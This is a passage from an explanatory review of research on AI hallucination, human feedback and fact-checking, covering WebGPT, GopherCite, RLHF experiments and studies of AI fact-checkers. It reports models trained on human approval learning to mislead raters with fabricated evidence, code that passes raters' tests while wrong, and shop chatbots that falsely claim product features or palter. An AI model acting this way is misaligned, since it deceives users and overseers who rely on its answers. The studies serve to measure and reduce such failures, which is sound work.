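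The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. It used human feedback but not reinforcement learning, which added little once the system could choose among many answers. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, counting ties as half.

The comparison with the demonstrators is better evidence about accuracy, because both sides supplied quotations. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations, hired new raters and told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. But both percentages reflect overall usefulness, and raters can prefer an answer because it is clearer. Nakano and colleagues did not measure hallucinations on these questions directly, because raters found subtle ones hard to spot. They report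 that the remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 and worse than people. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which counts as true but uninformative. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT mentioned the risk of cuts and angry people, while GPT-3, with an ordinary prompt, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. But WebGPT also said that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

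### GopherCite: exact quotations and declining to answer

DeepMind's system, GopherCite, came three months later. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built it on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite passed the user's question to Google Search rather than planning its own searches. It then read long extracts from the results and wrote an answer with one supporting quotation. When the model quoted, the software let it produce only text that appeared in the source, so it could not invent a quotation. Raters had to judge only whether the passage supported the answer.

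Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and supported, meaning it came with a quotation sufficient to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The best versions of the model met both standards on 80% of 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, and on 67% of 121 questions from ELI5. Reference answers and evidence chosen by people reached 83.5% on the Natural Questions set. Because there were so few questions, the margins of error are six or seven points either way.

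Menick and colleagues then had the system reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score for its best answer fell below a threshold. When the system attempted 70% of the questions, the share of good answers among those attempts rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. For every 100 questions from Natural Questions, it gave about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 good and 20 bad when it attempted everything. Declining removed about two-thirds of the bad answers, but also about a fifth of the good ones. For every 100 ELI5 questions, the bad answers fell from 33 to 14 and the good ones from 67 to 56.

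The reward model's score was a better guide to when to decline than the probability the language model assigned to its own answer. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 rated pairs, but it predicted whether raters would find an answer plausible and supported, not whether the answer was true.

### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues measured the gap between support and truth by having GopherCite's answers to TruthfulQA rated twice. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations judged 59.3% plausible and supported. In a separate evaluation, raters saw the answers without quotations, beside the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also rated supported, about 37% of all the answers were rated supported but were false. The raters with quotations therefore accepted at least about 48% of the false answers.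 That rate is high, but TruthfulQA's questions are designed to attract false answers.

GopherCite made some of these errors by quoting advertising or fiction. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true, but their instructions had not prepared them for quotations of this kind.

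The original Gopher, without search, answered 31.0% of the questions truthfully, more than GopherCite. But GopherCite was informative far more often, so the two were nearly level in the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, at 22.2% and 21.2%. WebGPT scored much higher on that combined measure, at 54%. One likely reason is that WebGPT's raters assessed the trustworthiness of sources, while GopherCite's system passed on search results regardless of quality. WebGPT and GopherCite also differed in their underlying models, search methods and tests, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap.

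Quotations let a rater compare two texts instead of recalling facts, which makes an open question resemble a closed-domain task such as summarization. But the user chooses the text to be summarized, while in WebGPT and GopherCite the model chose what to quote, and training favoured whatever choices convinced raters. A rater who sees one passage from a medical study may not know that several other studies failed to replicate its result. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to pick convincing evidence over representative evidence, and they expected this problem to get worse with more capable models.

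They saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions behind a question. They asked it about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, wording each question in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. Affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", tended to produce inaccurate answers more often than the other versions, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

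Some true statements are also hard to support with a short quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require a list of every president's occupations. Few websites state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote something can support the false answer more easily than the true one. Both teams suggested debate as a partial remedy, with a second model looking for evidence against the answer. Nakano and colleagues added that citations make answers look more authoritative, so users may rely on those answers too much.

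Both problems remain. In 2025, Google DeepMind again studied what evidence to show raters, and current models still make factual errors even when they can search the web.

### Schulman's argument about mismatched knowledge

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who worked on both InstructGPT and WebGPT, argued in a 2023 talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder that training a model to imitate written answers can cause hallucination. In his view, a language model has a store of facts from its original training, and further training on written answers mostly teaches it how to use that store. If an example gives the genre of *Star Wars* as science fiction and the model has already stored that fact, it learns to answer with facts it has stored.

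The problem starts when the writer of a training example knows something the model has not learned. Suppose an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never encountered the title *Solo*. The label is correct, but the model cannot distinguish it from a guess. Training on many such examples teaches the model to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the fact. Training on incorrect answers can teach it to withhold facts it has learned. Better-informed writers do not solve this problem, because they cannot see which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem in small models that learn from the answers of larger ones.

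Developers can include training examples that admit uncertainty, but these teach the model the wording without teaching it when to use it. Schulman proposed using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to admit uncertainty, because it scores answers that the model itself produces. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "I don't know" earns nothing. On familiar questions that the model gets right 90% of the time, answering earns 0.8 points on average. On obscure questions that it gets right 20% of the time, answering loses 0.6 points on average. Training then favours answering the familiar questions and saying "I don't know" to the obscure ones, as long as something inside the model distinguishes them. Schulman thought that models could make this distinction, at least for simple questions.

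Whoever assigns the score needs to know the right answer, but not what the model knows. Schulman's remedy therefore depends on outside checking at the reward stage, which he said RLHF provided poorly. The reward model learned from rankings, which did not show how much more correct one answer was than another. Long answers mixed true and false statements, and raters often lacked the information to check them. He said RLHF rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". In another talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the goal and the result.

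The InstructGPT results fit his argument loosely. Imitation worked well on tasks that supplied a text, where the model needs few facts of its own. It did not help on TruthfulQA, but RLHF did. However, TruthfulQA mainly tests whether models repeat popular errors, so it is weak evidence about how they behave when they don't know a fact.

Later experiments tested the claim about labels more directly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports a controlled study that varied the share of training examples containing facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes related work in which training on facts the model could probably already recall improved its accuracy on test questions.

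*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two further findings that suggest how the damage spreads. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that a model answers an unfamiliar question by imitating the responses it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. If those responses were specific facts, it invents a specific fact. This suggests that imitation alone could also remedy the problem if developers paired such questions with "I don't know" in training, though they would first have to find out which facts the model lacks. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

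The evidence on reinforcement learning is less favourable to Schulman's proposal as developers usually carried it out. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues reported that the usual sequence of imitation and then reinforcement learning did not make models more accurate and often led to more false statements. They traced the problem to both stages, and confirmed that training on unfamiliar knowledge can encourage hallucination. In their presentation of the work, they add that imitating more factual answers does not necessarily make a model more factual, which is what Schulman's account would predict. Wen and colleagues found that optimising for human approval during reinforcement learning also made wrong answers more convincing to raters.

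## The experiment in which human feedback made wrong answers more convincing

To test whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or merely more convincing, researchers need tasks with a known right answer that a hurried rater can easily miss. Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF on two such tasks and paid people to judge the models' answers before and after. Raters approved many more wrong answers after the training. Critics later repaired the code and re-ran part of the experiment, and in their version RLHF made the model more accurate. The original result is still evidence about how easily raters can be fooled, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than the paper's title suggests.

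### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people with no time limit had established which was correct. The model had to pick one of the two answers and write an argument for it. The programming task came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, with 34 tests per problem on average.

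Both models had about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 did the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder the programming. Each first learned by imitating examples, and then trained by reinforcement learning on one of these rewards:

- **Task-specific reward (reading):** a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages.
- **General reward (reading):** a reward model that learned from about 38,700 preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
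- **Programming reward:** one point for passing the two easiest tests. No large set of human verdicts existed, and in a pilot study raters had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

The final judgments came from 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 readers and 20 students, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more for correct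 verdicts.

Reading 3,700 words takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so a rater with three minutes has to search for the relevant lines. The model's argument is the most obvious guide to where they are.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
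| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Raters' error rate on the reading answers was 58.5%, well above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The scoring partly explains this. Raters gave their confidence on a five-step scale, and Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as disapproval, which made it an error whenever the answer was right.

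The false approval rate is the better measure of persuasion. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. Each rate is based on about 100 questions, so its margin of error is up to ten points either way, but the increases were 18 to 24 points.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result either. Raters also tried at least as hard when judging those answers. They used the full three minutes for reading-comprehension questions in both conditions, and for programs they spent slightly longer after the model was trained (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

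### How the trained models persuaded raters

Raters' written explanations help show what changed. One question was about what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer with loose reasoning about subscription income. After RLHF, it defended the same answer with what looked like long quotations, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. A rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

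The model invented evidence before RLHF too, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. It also contradicted itself, in one case arguing at length for answer A and then giving reasons for B. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and their logical errors were subtler. Some included real quotations from the passage that did not support the answer, which can mislead even a rater who looks them up.

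In programming, wrong answers from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while wrong answers from the model before this training typically failed the first test. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's passed every test the raters wrote. The trained model's code also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their tests, and training had taught the model to pass that kind of check.

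Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect wrong answers. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF-trained model, the best version they could find did little better than guessing. Like the variance-based detector that failed on TruthfulQA's myths, this type of probe worked on one kind of error but not on another.

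### A control run rewarded for being right

If the faulty reward caused the effect, a perfect reward should remove most of it. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward that depended only on the gold label in the reading task and on the full set of tests in the programming task. On a random 160 of the 250 questions for each task, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate grew much less than under the original rewards. The model therefore seems to become misleading because training rewards something other than correctness, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

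This control is more convincing for programming, because raters became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. In the reading task, the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so the model had no incentive to improve its arguments. Many arguments stayed unpersuasive, and raters resorted to answering "not sure". Those answers keep false approvals low without making raters better at spotting errors.

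### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report finding problems in this experiment's code when they set out to build on it. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so the scores could reflect whether an argument sounded right but not whether the passage supported it.

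The model in training was also at a disadvantage, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. RLHF therefore taught the model to argue better for answers that were mostly guesses. Under the general reward, its accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after, and random guessing between the two options would give 50%. In a reproduction of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

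In their repaired version, Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the older model or the older prompt, but they lacked the computing budget to find out which.

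They re-ran only one of the three settings and recruited no raters, so nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired model's remaining errors. The programming task had milder flaws. The experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code. But the reward in this task resembled the way raters checked programs, so the programming result is more reliable than the reading results.

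According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that it had limited the reward models' information on purpose, because real raters cannot check a long document in a few minutes. The team added that the judges in an earlier study of debate had also worked without the full text. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other help, such as software that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the choice to limit the information.

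The critics are right about reading tasks, because a developer who has the passage has no reason to withhold it from the reward model. The set-up better resembles questions about obscure facts, where the model may never have learned the answer and a rater without sources cannot check it. InstructGPT's raters were in that position on open questions. The human data are still informative, because arguments trained against a reward model that lacked the passage fooled raters who had all of it.

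It is unclear how far those data apply to current systems, because the models were small and are now old. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the raters' skill or time. More time would probably have helped, since readers without a time limit had produced the gold labels, but it helps only when the material given to the rater contains the answer.

### When the chatbot has the facts and the customer does not

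*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that missing information cannot explain. The researchers built a simulated shop in which a chatbot advised customers on three products. The chatbot had a table listing eight features of each product, sometimes with a gap, while the customer saw at most the prices. A large Llama model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations as soon as they ended. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller Llama chatbots. The feedback was simulated, but the procedure was otherwise standard RLHF.

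In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what these chatbots claimed about the cheapest product. The table gives the share of replies asserting that it had the feature the customer wanted:

| Chatbot's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table did not specify the feature, the chatbot admitted uncertainty 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% of the time afterwards. When the feature was absent, two out of three replies contradicted the correct answer, which was in the chatbot's instructions. The simulated customer could not see the table and preferred good news.

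Liang and colleagues borrow the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard to whether they are true. Their index of it is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the customer and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between the two across many statements. A model that asserts what it considers likely scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose claims also depend on the truth, only in reverse. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its own estimates scores near 1.

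RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The chatbots' multiple-choice answers had changed less than their claims to customers, which suggests that they mostly still had the facts but had stopped reporting them, though a multiple-choice probability is only a rough measure of belief. This would matter for choosing a remedy, because supplying more facts does not help a model that already has the right one and is rewarded for saying something else.

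A fact-checker that labels each statement true or false would also miss some of the damage. Liang and colleagues use the term "paltering" for true statements chosen to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. They scored each customer's outcome from −1, for buying a product that lacked the required feature, to 1, for buying the cheapest one that had it. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on this scale before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards.

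A related fault is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them, right or wrong, to win their approval. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. The shop chatbots' sycophancy score on TrustLLM, a general benchmark, rose from 0.685 to 0.700 after RLHF, too small a change to mean much. The source of the feedback may matter more. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they doubt that this is strong evidence about training on feedback from paid raters. Users usually ask because they do not know the answer, and they may have firm views about what it should be.

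### Feedback after the outcome

A customer who is told that a television has 8K resolution is pleased with the advice until they plug the television in and find that it doesn't. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang and colleagues moved the rating to after the customer had learned the outcome. The simulated customer talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, learned how the purchase had turned out, and only then compared the two conversations. Raising the customer's hopes with an overoptimistic answer no longer improved the rating, because it didn't change the product the customer got.

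They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, each of whom had to find a product that met a given requirement:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

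The top row shows the kind of rating that RLHF normally collects. The two chatbots' ratings were nearly the same, with the misleading one rated very slightly better. Unlike the training feedback, these ratings came from real people, but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants chose from fixed questions with prepared replies.

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight can help even if the outcomes come from the AI's own simulation of the world, as long as the simulation is independent of what the chatbot told the customer. A mistaken simulation would still produce mistaken feedback, but the chatbot could not raise its rating by misleading the customer. In the shop, a table of product features determines whether the purchase was good, so hindsight is a delayed outside check.

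Many factual claims have no such moment of discovery. Someone who reads the wrong name for the mother of Afonso II of Portugal may never find out, and so may never complain. On TrustLLM's hallucination tests, which had nothing to do with shopping, the average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after hindsight training. Ordinary RLHF thus barely lowered the score, and hindsight training raised it modestly.

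### Errors that survive accurate rewards

The control run suggested that a reward for true correctness largely avoids the problem. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) complicates this with a study of models that answer questions about images, where a person can check a claim by looking. The 65 volunteers had 20 seconds to decide whether a statement matched a picture, and five people judged each item. For a photograph of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

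The resulting dataset has 2,728 items. Of these, 1,114 involve obvious errors, which at least four of the five volunteers caught. Another 715 involve elusive errors, which at most two caught, or three if they were slow. The remaining 899 contain no error.

Pang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters using DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a reward for correctness alone. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 77%. They then had ten people judge false sentences from the model's image descriptions, 100 written before training and 100 after. The judges recognized 70% of the earlier sentences as false and 60% of the later ones. Wen and colleagues' reading and programming models had learned to score well on a flawed reward, but here the reward was right and the remaining errors still seem to have become harder to spot. One likely reason is that training removes obvious errors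 more readily than subtle ones.

Errors can become harder to spot without more of them going unnoticed. If the two measurements applied to the same answers, about 12 in every 100 answers would have been wrong and unnoticed before training, and about 9 afterwards. They don't quite, because the prompt for the descriptions included an instruction to make bold guesses about unclear details. The ten-point fall in detection could also be partly chance, since the experiment tested one model with 100 sentences per version.

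Their remedy, DAPO-V, makes an error cost more when people tend to miss it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the reward is

$$R = C - \lambda\,(1 - a)\,(1 - C),$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $a$ is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A correct answer always earns 1. An error about the boat's material costs $0.8\lambda$, and an error about the sky costs $0.2\lambda$. During training, $\lambda$ rises whenever the average of these weighted errors exceeds a set budget and falls when it drops below.

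On questions about elusive errors, the model's accuracy was 33% before training, 57% with the plain correctness reward and 65% with DAPO-V. Two smaller models also scored 5 to 10 points higher with DAPO-V than with the plain reward. People detected 77% of the false sentences the DAPO-V model still produced, a higher share than for either of the other versions.

DAPO-V needs more outside checking than ordinary training on correctness. Someone must review a reference answer for each question, and several people must attempt the items so that the developer knows which errors people miss. The volunteers' results apply to people like them who have 20 seconds to look at a picture. A developer who wanted the same penalty for medical or legal answers would have to measure what doctors or lawyers overlook.

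## Google DeepMind's comparison of human and AI fact-checkers

If hurried raters miss errors, a developer could instead use a program that checks claims by looking things up. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compared such a program with paid raters on sentences from real chatbot answers. The program was more accurate overall, but the raters did better on the sentences where its confidence was lowest, so combining the two worked better than using either alone.

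### The sentences, the raters and the checker

The test set held 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024, when the product was still called Bard. Three people specially trained in fact-checking judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the reference label.

DeepMind tested 475 raters from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. It had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The raters could search the web. They were to count a sentence as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the researchers scored an answer of "can't confidently assess" as an error.

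The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that DeepMind had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select word-for-word quotations from the results.
4. Explain how the quotations bear on each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with formatting faults, which left about 33. They took the majority verdict as the checker's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the checker's confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 runs returned "accurate", the confidence was 91%.

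Individual raters matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of a sentence's raters 80.6%, and the checker 87.7%. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which would narrow the checker's lead to 3 percentage points.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so Jain and colleagues accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote otherwise. This rule sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to the raters. On those sentences, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. In a later round, raters who also saw the checker's search results and quotations reached 84.5%.

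| Who gives the verdict | The 280 doubtful sentences | All 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Checker, with raters on doubtful sentences | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with evidence shown to raters | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Routing also saves labour. Raters averaged about 25 sentences an hour, so rating every sentence 5.5 times takes about 420 hours. Rating only the 280 doubtful sentences takes about 60 hours, or somewhat more if those are slower to check.

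The improvement over the checker alone is small because most of the checker's errors were outside the 280 doubtful sentences. Its accuracy figures imply about 236 errors in total, with about 111 in the doubtful sentences. It made the other 125 or so with higher confidence, so nobody reviews them under this rule. Even perfect raters on the doubtful sentences would have brought the combined accuracy to only about 93.5%.

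Like other signals from inside a model, the confidence score needed outside validation. Jain and colleagues needed gold labels to tell that 62% was a good threshold. They chose it using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is. But any threshold in a range below 74% also beat the checker alone, so the finding doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

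### Evidence helped raters and verdicts misled them

Jain and colleagues next tried nine ways of showing the checker's work to raters. Each went to a separate group of about 72 people, and a tenth group worked unaided. The table gives the average accuracy of single raters on the 280 doubtful sentences, divided by whether the checker's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | All 280 | Checker right | Checker wrong |
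|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the other two in its row. Raters who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means trusting an assistant when one would have done better alone. It is especially harmful on doubtful sentences, because the checker is wrong on about 40% of them.

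Showing raters quotations without a verdict helped when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With no verdict to adopt, a rater has to read the quotations and decide what they show. The quotations may also have been sound even when the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Neither warnings nor bonuses prevented over-reliance on the AI fact-checker. Raters saw warnings in several places on the screen that the information could be misleading and that the predicted verdict could be wrong. The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters when the checker was wrong.

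The six-point gain from quotations was statistically significant ($p = 0.023$), but that is modest evidence by itself. If all nine forms of assistance had been useless, there would still have been roughly a 20% chance of seeing a difference at least that large in one of them.

An earlier experiment supports the pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge the truth of claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Participants with no help were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those who read ten Wikipedia passages and 74% for those who read a short ChatGPT explanation based on the same passages.

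People took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the passages and 49% for people who had neither. Some participants said they found the explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

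### Why the benefit faded

Raters improved with practice. In a third wave of experiments, which drew on the same pool of people, single unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. They scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

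Jain and colleagues attribute the change to the raters' higher starting point. Practised raters have presumably learned to find good sources, so the checker's searches save them less work and add less information, but its wrong verdicts can still mislead them.

Much of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice. The 89.3% came from the first wave, but the researchers opened the 91.3% experiment to everyone who had taken part before, to collect enough votes per sentence. In the third wave, where both groups were experienced, the combination scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who had evidence.

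Developers therefore have to retest a form of assistance as raters and AI checkers change, and the checker tested here is old. A better checker might leave fewer sentences where people can add anything, or it might leave the same number of much harder ones.

### When false statements are rare

When errors are rare, a checker can have high accuracy even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose a model produces 1,000 sentences, of which 20 are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false ones but also flags 10% of the true ones:

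| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false sentences | 16 | 4 |
| 980 true sentences | 98 | 882 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are correct, but the checker is right about 898 of the 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 89.8%. A program that passed every sentence would be 98% accurate but catch no errors. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of research on automated fact-checking, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) note that measures such as accuracy can mislead in this way when one label is much more common than the other.

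The share of false statements varies with the questions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Of the claims that annotators could judge true or false, 21% were false. At that rate, the same imaginary checker would correctly flag 168 of every 1,000 sentences and wrongly flag 79, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right.

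Each error therefore costs more to find when errors are rarer. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for human verification. If people checked every flagged sentence at that price, each confirmed error would cost about $11 when 21% of sentences are false and about $53 when 2% are.

A second opinion can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are independent of the first checker's. If a rater with the same error rates as the imaginary checker reviewed the 114 alarms, the rater would confirm about 13 of the 16 real errors and only 10 of the 98 false alarms. More than half of the sentences flagged twice would then contain real errors. But a rater who simply accepts the checker's verdict removes no false alarms. Over-reliance is most harmful here because most of the alarms are wrong.

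### Who checks the gold labels

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with gold labels, which also come from people. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect checker would score 95%, and a checker that shared the labellers' mistakes could score higher. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of their labels by hand and found them very accurate.

Niwa and colleagues tested their labels by having two more annotators judge 50 of the claims again. All the verdicts agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators worked from the passage that had decided each original verdict, so their agreement shows that people read the passage the same way, not that a wider search would have found no contrary evidence. For 29% of all the claims, the original annotators had not found enough information to decide.

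Longer and more specialised texts are much harder to label. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied research reports that AI systems had written by searching and combining many sources. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed questions in an area where they had published, then chose the resulting reports they felt most confident checking.

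The researchers hid test claims, whose answers they already knew, among the claims that the specialists had to judge. They made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or attributing a finding to the wrong source. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

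The specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims in the test set. Because 120 of those claims were false, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 errors came from accepting false claims.

Huang and colleagues then changed the specialists' task from labelling to auditing. An AI checker examined the same claims and had to submit evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The specialist decided whether that evidence was stronger than the existing justification. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger checkers.

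In the first round, the specialists changed their minds about 80% of the time when they had been wrong and the checker was right, and held firm about 83% of the time when they had been right and the checker was wrong. But when both had been wrong, as happened with 11% of the hidden claims, the specialists never found the error. Auditing corrects mistakes that only one side makes, so later rounds could correct mistakes both sides made only when a better checker brought new evidence.

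Some of the improvement may have come from the specialists growing familiar with the reports as they rechecked the same claims. On the finished benchmark, the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, matched 83.4% of the labels when it ran on GPT-4.1, well ahead of its rivals. This result may be circular, because two versions of DeepFact-Eval supplied the challenges in the second and third rounds and the labels may reflect its tendencies. Huang and colleagues recognise this risk and plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

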